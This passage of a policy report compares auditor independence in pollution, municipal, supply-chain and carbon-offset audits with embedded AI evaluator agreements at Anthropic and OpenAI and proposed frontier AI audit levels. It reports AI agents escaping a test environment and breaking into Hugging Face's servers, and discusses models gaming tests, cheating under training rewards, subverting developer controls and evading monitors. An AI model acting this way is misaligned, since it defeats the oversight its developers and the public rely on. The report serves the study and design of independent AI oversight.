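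J-PAL's account gives no figures on whether the statewide scheme has made reports more accurate. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

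India's national Environment Audit Rules, in force since 29 August 2025, also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique from Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility. In AI policy, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours payment models in which auditors do not depend directly on the audited company for money.

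A 2011 reform in Italy comes closer to testing the effect of who picks the auditor. Italian municipalities must have professional auditors review their budgets and accounts. Mayors could choose these auditors until the reform introduced a random draw. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared municipalities that had already switched with those still waiting. Mayors could not control the date, so the comparison is nearly as good as an experiment.

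Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, and 57% were reappointed for a second term. Afterwards, both figures were about 1% or less. Municipalities with randomly drawn auditors increased their debt repayments by 9% and their net budget surpluses by 8%. They did this mainly by collecting over 20% more property tax, which came from taxing more property rather than raising rates.

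Improvements were larger where the last auditor chosen under the old system was in a first term and could still be reappointed. This fits the model, because *V* was higher for those auditors. They were also larger where the randomly drawn auditor lived at least an hour away, which suggests that social ties had been part of the problem.

The Italian auditors advise municipalities throughout the year as well as checking their accounts, so their work is more like a culture assessor's than chimney sampling is. But Vannutelli measured the municipalities' finances, not the accuracy of the auditors' reports. The reform also changed more than the selection method, because it introduced experience requirements for larger municipalities.

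According to the abstract of a newer version, the benefits increased with the auditors' expertise. Vannutelli sees this as a sign of a possible trade-off between bias and information, because a mayor may pick a friendly auditor but may also know which auditors understand the town. Random selection removes both the favouritism and the benefit of that knowledge, so it works best when everyone in the pool is competent. It may also be hard to keep, since large municipalities won back the power to appoint the heads of their audit committees in December 2019.

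### Who is on the audit team

Neither reform shows much about how to put together an audit team. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied this in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, using 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company did the audits between 2004 and 2009, checking whether factories supplying international brands followed rules on matters such as child labour, wages, working hours and safety.

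The researchers compared audits of the same factory and controlled for factors such as team size and the number of earlier audits. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| All-female team, compared with an all-male one | 0.35 more |
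| Mixed team, compared with an all-male one | Nearly 0.5 more |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | 0.14 more |
| One more year's service for the longest-serving member | More, but by less with each year |
| A member with a graduate degree | No clear difference |

The differences are small, and the study is observational. The auditing company assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, rather than at random. If it sent better-trained auditors to factories where it expected problems, training would appear to uncover more violations than it really did. Short and colleagues found no sign of this bias in their checks, but they cannot rule it out and call for randomised experiments.

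The researchers also had no rechecks, so they know how many violations the auditors reported but not how many there were. A team could have reported more violations because it was more observant or because it was pettier. The Gujarat researchers could tell the difference because someone had repeated the measurements.

Subject to those limits, the result on earlier visits is relevant to culture assessments. An auditor who returns may look for the same problems as last time and overlook the same ones, or may have become friendly with the managers. Managers of auditing companies told the researchers that sending back auditors who already knew the site could save time. The study counts a team as familiar if at least one member had visited the site before, so it cannot show whether replacing only some of the team would be enough.

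The findings on male and female auditors may depend on the industry. Most of the factories were in industries that employ mainly women, such as clothing and electronics, though the researchers had no data on each factory's workforce. Auditors said that female workers spoke more openly to women, while some male managers found it harder to do so. A mixed team seems sensible for a site where both men and women work, but the study does not show that female auditors would report more problems at, say, a refinery with a mostly male maintenance crew.

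Who paid for the audit made a much smaller difference here than the reforms did in Gujarat, possibly because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that paid therefore had less opportunity to shop around for a lenient auditor. This would fit the view that letting the auditee choose its auditor does more harm than letting it pay, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies measured different things in different industries.

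### When nobody can measure the right answer

An engineer in Gujarat could check an auditor's report by measuring the same chimney again, which would show roughly what the auditor should have written. Safety culture assessments have no equivalent check, so when two teams at Hanford disagreed about whether people were reluctant to raise concerns, no further measurement could settle the matter.

The model assumes that an auditor knows the truth and decides whether to report it. Culture assessors may lean towards a client without noticing, and an experiment with forensic experts suggests how easily this can happen. Researchers gave more than 100 psychologists and psychiatrists the same offenders' files, but led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* says the deception was needed because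 lawyers in real cases seek out experts likely to agree with them.

The experts scored each offender's risk of committing another crime. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, and UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* reports that the gaps were often larger than the usual margin of error for these tests. Not every expert was biased, but many participants still did not think the problem applied to them after the researchers sent them their scores, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Penalties cannot deter a bias that people don't know they have. Preventing the client from choosing the assessor may help more, because the assessor then has less reason to feel they are on the client's side.

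Auditors of carbon offsets also have to rely on judgement. When a developer sells credits for protecting a forest, for example, the auditor must decide how many trees would have been cut down without the project. Developers choose and pay their auditors. Cynthia Giles, who has studied these audits, argues in Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) that auditors may therefore interpret evidence in their clients' favour, even if unconsciously.

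Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, point out that most projects researchers have closely examined greatly exaggerated their benefits. Their related study looked at 95 projects that had overstated their credits despite passing audits. Verra, the registry that approved them, objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers picked these projects from 2,485 registered ones because they already knew the credits were overstated. Verra has a commercial interest in defending its projects, but it is right that such a sample cannot show how often auditors fail. The study also lacks a comparison with auditors whom the projects had not chosen.

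Pay for accuracy would be the most dangerous of the Gujarat reforms to copy in a culture assessment. The nearest equivalent would be to pay assessors according to how closely their verdict matched a second team's. If an assessor noticed a serious problem that four out of five teams would miss, they would usually earn more by leaving it out, so the scheme would reward conventional opinions.

A second team can still check the evidence behind a verdict. It could read a sample of the assessors' notes, confirm that they interviewed the people selected at random, and independently measure how long hazard reports had waited for an answer. The NRC already does some of this with contractors' assessments. Such checks would catch an assessor who had skipped the night shift, but not one who had heard the night shift's complaints and wrongly judged them minor.

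Random assignment and pooled payment transfer more easily because neither depends on knowing the right answer. An industry could collect a fixed fee from every company and have a regulator draw the assessors from a qualified list. A company could object to a conflict of interest if someone else ruled on the objection. The same team might stay for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for audits with high start-up costs, because outsiders need time to understand a complex organisation, but the evidence on returning auditors is a reason to limit how long they stay.

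Random assignment would also make lenient assessors easier to spot. Suppose 40% of sites have a serious cultural weakness that a competent assessor would find, and each assessor visits 20 sites drawn at random. A competent assessor would have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of finding no weak sites, so anyone who reported none would deserve a closer look. If each assessor visited only three sites, the chance would be 22%, and a clean record would be little evidence of leniency. The method therefore suits an industry with hundreds of sites much better than one with a handful of companies.

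## Anthropic and OpenAI: outside evaluators working inside the company

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, too few to learn much from assigning evaluators at random. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, choose their own evaluators. In autumn 2026 both companies agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company for a sustained period with access close to an employee's. These evaluators mostly study AI models and the systems meant to control them, so their work is not a safety culture assessment. But the terms of the agreements set what an outsider at an AI company may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish, and a culture assessor would have to negotiate the same points.

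### Testing from outside

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, often with very little time. According to KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the company's Astra model but got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

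Companies could also control what evaluators published. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of the results (METR, 2026).

Apollo Research tests whether AI models work against their developers. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argues that tests of a finished model come too late and miss too much. A model could do serious damage inside the company long before its release, and it may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. For many risks, how a company supervises a model matters as much as the model itself. An evaluator who only sends questions to a model can't find out whether staff follow up on warnings from their monitoring system.

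In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that they planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data, so under the original plan they would have written their report from incomplete records.

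### Two pledges and a dispute over publication

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI progress and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wanted the evaluators to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in opening up to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

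Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators editorial freedom. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports and said it normally redacted only confidential information.

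The companies reasonably feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about safety. For example, a company may want to hide how it rewards a model during training, while an evaluator may need those details to explain why the model cheats.

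One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. An observer from the company could make employees as cautious as Hanford staff were when managers escorted them to their interviews. Another measure was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets better, but only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist, and a ban would make it harder for any of them to compare companies.

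### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)).

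Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators also work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for the team to get a second opinion from colleagues.

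The exception for privileged material could matter most after an accident. A company that expects a lawsuit may have its lawyers run the internal investigation, which can keep some of the most informative documents from outside evaluators. The Baker Panel faced the same problem at BP.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information. For example, if METR found that Anthropic's monitoring system missed a particular kind of sabotage, Anthropic might redact the details because an attacker could use them. Readers would still learn that METR had found a weakness, and METR could tell them whether it thought the redaction was justified. They could not check the finding themselves,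 but Anthropic would risk a public complaint from METR if it redacted a passage merely because it was embarrassing.

METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators on the second tier have less access but similar publication rights. Those on the first carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, on the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. A trial period is sensible for an untested evaluator, but an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to be agreeable, and Anthropic can block its report during the trial.

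### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest agreement with a published team size and duration, under which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo will publish one report on training and a second on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI would detect such attempts.

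METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on its scope.

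Transluce, a research nonprofit, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A follow-up of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would also cover how test results influence release decisions. Those decisions could reveal more about OpenAI's priorities than the tests do, because they require the company to weigh safety against deadlines.

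Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may be useful, but a team that helps fix a company's training is poorly placed to judge that training for the public.

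Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically difficult. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

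### What employees may tell Apollo

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo's evaluators may talk to. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says the evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

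Apollo also cannot publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

One reason to require confirmation is that an engineer may misremember a training run or repeat a rumour. The NRC also forbids its assessors to rely on one person's account until another source supports it, but they look for that source themselves, whereas Apollo may have to ask the company it is assessing.

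The rule is much more restrictive for questions about culture than for technical ones. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo may be able to find the gap in the logs. But if the engineer says that people on the team are afraid to delay a release, the only other evidence may be employees who say the same. OpenAI would then have to confirm officially that its staff are afraid. The rule may do little harm in the pilot, since Apollo was not hired to study culture, but it would severely limit a culture assessment.

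None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, where employees message one another. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected to this omission. A company has reasons to keep outsiders from browsing private messages, which can contain personal and irrelevant material, but these messages also record what people said before they knew an evaluator would ask.

### The two companies compared

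| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on the team? | Six METR employees | Six people from Apollo, and others from METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Who chose them? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| How long do they stay? | Amodei pledged "ongoing" access | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| What may they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Models and records agreed for each assessment, without Slack |
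| Whom may they talk to? | Employees may share information as with a colleague | OpenAI approves the employees Apollo talks to |
| Who controls the report? | METR, subject to redactions in defined categories that it can contest publicly | Apollo writes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can have evidence removed and restricts the use of employees' statements |
| Who must act on it? | METR cannot order changes | The assessors cannot order changes |

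Anthropic's terms are better for an evaluator who does not know in advance where the problems are. An evaluator with a fixed list of questions can test a company's answers, but the most useful discovery may come from a question that is not on the list. At OpenAI, for example, Redwood and METR had to notice for themselves that transcripts were missing.

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that their access is "nothing like employee level". None of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The pilots may lead to something broader, but Altman had promised employee-like access two months earlier.

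### What the evaluators had asked for

Apollo and METR had each proposed principles before OpenAI settled its agreements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, recommends that evaluators verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo warned that the evaluations could achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored the findings when making decisions.

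The OpenAI pilot follows Apollo's basic design. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo had set out four claims that a developer must be able to make, and the pilot examines all of them:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
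- The developer would detect the reasoning behind it.

Specific claims make it harder for a company to respond to a critical report with general assurances. But the third claim is very hard to verify. If a model attempts subversion in one of every 100,000 sessions and Apollo examines 50,000 sessions drawn at random, Apollo has about a 61% chance of finding no attempts. If Apollo can only see sessions from certain periods, it could also miss attempts made at other times.

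METR published its proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms largely meet the request about redactions. Anthropic also permits staff to share information, which makes interviews easier, although employees may still worry that a manager will find out they talked.

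OpenAI made an important concession by letting Apollo explain the limits on its work. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks that summer. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and afterwards the evaluators could not independently disclose which parts of their public summary OpenAI had redacted. However, Apollo's interviews fall well short of what METR asked for. OpenAI knows which employees it has approved for them, and the group is small, so it could more easily identify an employee who criticises the company.

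More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter from evaluators that also called for protection from retaliation. Three dismissals at OpenAI soon made that demand seem more urgent.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and alignment, about a week before they published a letter of protest on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

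Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied it. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang did not make the same claim about contact with evaluators but warned that colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

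OpenAI's account is very different. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information. They described a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter mentioned. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still committed to embedding outside assessors. OpenAI had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

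Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The company may have good legal reasons not to, and researchers can be sincere about safety and still mishandle confidential documents. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from talking to outside evaluators. At Hanford, Walter Tamosaitis's removal was a warning to his colleagues whether or not it was illegal. An OpenAI employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over contact with METR, and doesn't know what he did wrong, has good reason to avoid METR altogether.

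A list of approved employees could protect the people on it, because they would know that the company has authorised the conversation. It would not help an employee who has noticed a problem but is not on the list, and even an approved employee may be unsure which details are safe to share. OpenAI could reduce employees' fear of speaking by letting someone outside the company examine the investigation and publish a conclusion without the confidential details.

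### Can six people do the job?

Gyges argues that METR, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, could not even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raises a similar objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and to leave some important ones unread. He still prefers this to having no outsiders inside the company.

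Six people are enough to run the interviews for a culture assessment. If an AI company has 4,000 employees and assessors want to interview a tenth of them, the share the NRC expects at a nuclear plant, three pairs each doing four interviews a day would finish in about seven weeks. But six people are much too few to follow every training run, incident and internal test at a company whose AI systems work around the clock, so METR will have to state in its reports which areas the team did not reach.

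### Friends, money and future access

METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people they audited would normally have to step aside. The comparison is fair, and the Italian reform of municipal audits also suggested that social ties matter even without bribery.

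The standard reply is that few people understand these systems without having worked alongside the people who build them. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs skills against possible bias. But someone from accountancy or nuclear safety could do the tasks that don't require rare expertise, such as interviewing employees, comparing written policy with practice and checking who on the team has friends in the company. Gyges suggests that METR should hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be cheap and would address much of the criticism.

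METR takes no fees from AI companies. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, so it hardly depends on any one client for cash. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which Gyges estimates could be worth many millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that was funded by the foundation Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof. Such an indirect link is a weaker form of influence than a contract the company can cancel, but METR's readers should still know about it.

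Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. In September Anthropic named the consultancy its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Faculty's chief executive has said that independence and transparency are critical. Accenture stands to lose other business if Anthropic dislikes its findings, as TÜV SÜD did with Vale. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

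Access can influence an evaluator even when the company doesn't pay for the evaluation. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed.

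In the model of the Gujarat auditors, *V* stood for the value of a client's future business. For METR, *V* is mostly the value of future access. Even if a central fund paid evaluators, Anthropic or OpenAI could still refuse them access.

The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, does not solve the problem either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that it cannot address the use of future access as leverage. He also objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The failure to check for pending offers is a serious gap because an AI company can pay far more than a nonprofit.

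METR has some protection at Anthropic. If the company expelled it after a critical report, METR could say so publicly, which would embarrass a company that has praised independent evaluation. Evaluators have less protection at OpenAI because most of the agreements with a known length are short. OpenAI can let an awkward evaluator's pilot expire without dismissing anyone or explaining why.

### Are they like bank examiners?

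Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. A bank's staff know its risks better than any outsider, so an examiner who works there every day is more likely to notice trouble before it harms the public. This is also a good argument for placing evaluators inside AI companies.

METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. An examiner works for a government agency that can force the bank to change. The bank can't choose a different agency or dismiss the examiner, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. Gyges, writing a month before Anthropic published its terms, considered the comparison so misleading that it could undermine real regulation. Krell adds that large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with the process. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

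METR can tell the public what it thinks of Anthropic, whereas American bank examiners' ratings of individual banks are confidential. For now, METR resembles the Baker Panel more than a bank examiner, because it is an outside group that a company lets in, and it can publish an unwelcome report but cannot make anyone act on it. However, BP had less freedom than Anthropic to choose its outside reviewers.

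### What the evaluators have published since

METR has published several reviews since Anthropic announced the new terms, but they do not yet show how well those terms work. The first, published on 20 October, examined Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they began the review under an earlier agreement, which gave Anthropic a veto, and relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes to the wording and method but not to the conclusions. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

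On 22 October, ten weeks after the summer exercise at OpenAI ended, METR and Redwood published a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they had not verified the fixes. An assessor who cannot return to check is in a weaker position than the IAEA team that went back to Borssele, even though that visit was brief.

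METR's third review, on 5 November, covered Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research. In its list of publications, METR does not attribute any of its reports up to that date to the new access. At OpenAI, Apollo's four months will run until at least mid-March 2027.

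## Audit levels, pledges and laws for frontier AI developers

METR and Apollo each negotiated their terms with the company they were about to examine. Researchers, developers and governments have proposed general rules for auditing AI companies, and some of these rules would leave less to negotiation. The proposals differ most in how much of the company an auditor may examine and in what happens if the auditor finds something wrong.

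### Auditing the company instead of one model

In January 2026, Miles Brundage of the nonprofit AVERI and a large group of colleagues published a detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of the colleagues work at METR, Apollo and other organisations that could carry out such audits, so they stand to gain if companies commission more audits.

They argue that an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company that built it. For example, the auditor may test the public model while staff use a riskier one internally. The company may loosen a filter a week after the test, making the results out of date. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one chat may help someone who splits the task across several. The company may also protect its product well but leave its servers exposed, so that a thief can copy the model and run it without safeguards.

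Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors examine a company's models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and its governance together. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for a tenth of its computing power may have trained a model unknown to the auditors. Governance includes who approves a release, how staff respond to incidents, and the safety culture. If auditors learn from interviews that one team habitually cuts corners, they know where to look for missing safeguards and which documents to distrust.

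### Four levels of assurance

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe a company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, written statements from the company | Tests for dangerous capabilities, interviews with key staff | Possible already |
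| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to key systems, samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, comparing its decisions with its policies | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Reviewing major decisions as they happen, automatic monitoring, a safety culture assessment | Possibly early 2027 |
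| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice visits | Several independent teams checking hardware and looking for deliberate deception | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that heavy investment would begin soon.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company says about its own practices. An AAL-2 auditor can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked test results, but has to assume that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is lying. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for parties that don't trust each other at all, such as the United States and China checking each other's compliance with an agreement.

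Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's work at Anthropic is open-ended, like an AAL-3 audit, but Anthropic withholds privileged documents and model architecture, which an AAL-3 auditor could examine.

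### Why culture appears at the third level

The proposal names a safety culture assessment among its methods only at AAL-3, probably because auditors have more access at that level. They may interview anyone relevant, read internal messages and watch managers decide whether to delay a release. AAL-2 auditors interview staff in several departments and compare practice with policy, so they would pick up some evidence about culture, but they could easily miss problems in a team they had not sampled.

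Waiting for AAL-3 would be a mistake, because a culture assessor needs people and documents, not the inner workings of a model or cryptographic records of its training. The IAEA completes a culture review of a nuclear plant in two to three weeks. Brundage and colleagues put culture among the slow-moving parts of a company, which auditors might examine once or twice a year. A developer could commission such an assessment now, while engineers work on the technology for the higher levels. When Brundage and colleagues published their proposal, they knew of no explicit outside assessment of safety culture at any frontier AI company.

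### Independence rules and payment

The proposal would ban lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Audit firms would keep their audits separate from consulting and other work. People would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. Since few people have the expertise, a recent employee could still take a narrow technical role as a subcontractor if the exception was publicly disclosed. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for an auditor who accepts weak terms.

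Audit firms should also avoid depending on one client. In other fields, a client raises concern when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier AI developers would need at least seven clients to keep each under 15%, and there may not be seven that want to hire it. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore suggests that the threshold may need to be higher for AI auditing, or that firms could take on other kinds of clients.

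An auditor can still worry about the next contract. The proposal lists other sources of money: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-risk work, or a levy on the industry. It doesn't choose between them, but at AAL-3 someone other than the auditee would have to pay. The Gujarat experiment supports a central pool, although the researchers also assigned the auditors and rechecked their work.

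Brundage and colleagues are particularly interested in insurers, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This incentive works for ordinary accidents. But if a policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $200 million or $200 billion, so it has little reason to pay for an audit of the worst dangers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that insurance suits the risks of everyday AI use better than the uncertain risks of developing AI.

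Auditors would also need accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. A new body would set their standards, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Governments would approve the new body's standards, but it could pay its staff more than a government agency does.

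The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full audit report. Other employees could read a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. The new body would discipline bad auditors but not AI companies with bad results, so somebody else would have to make those companies act.

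### Following a framework and having a good one

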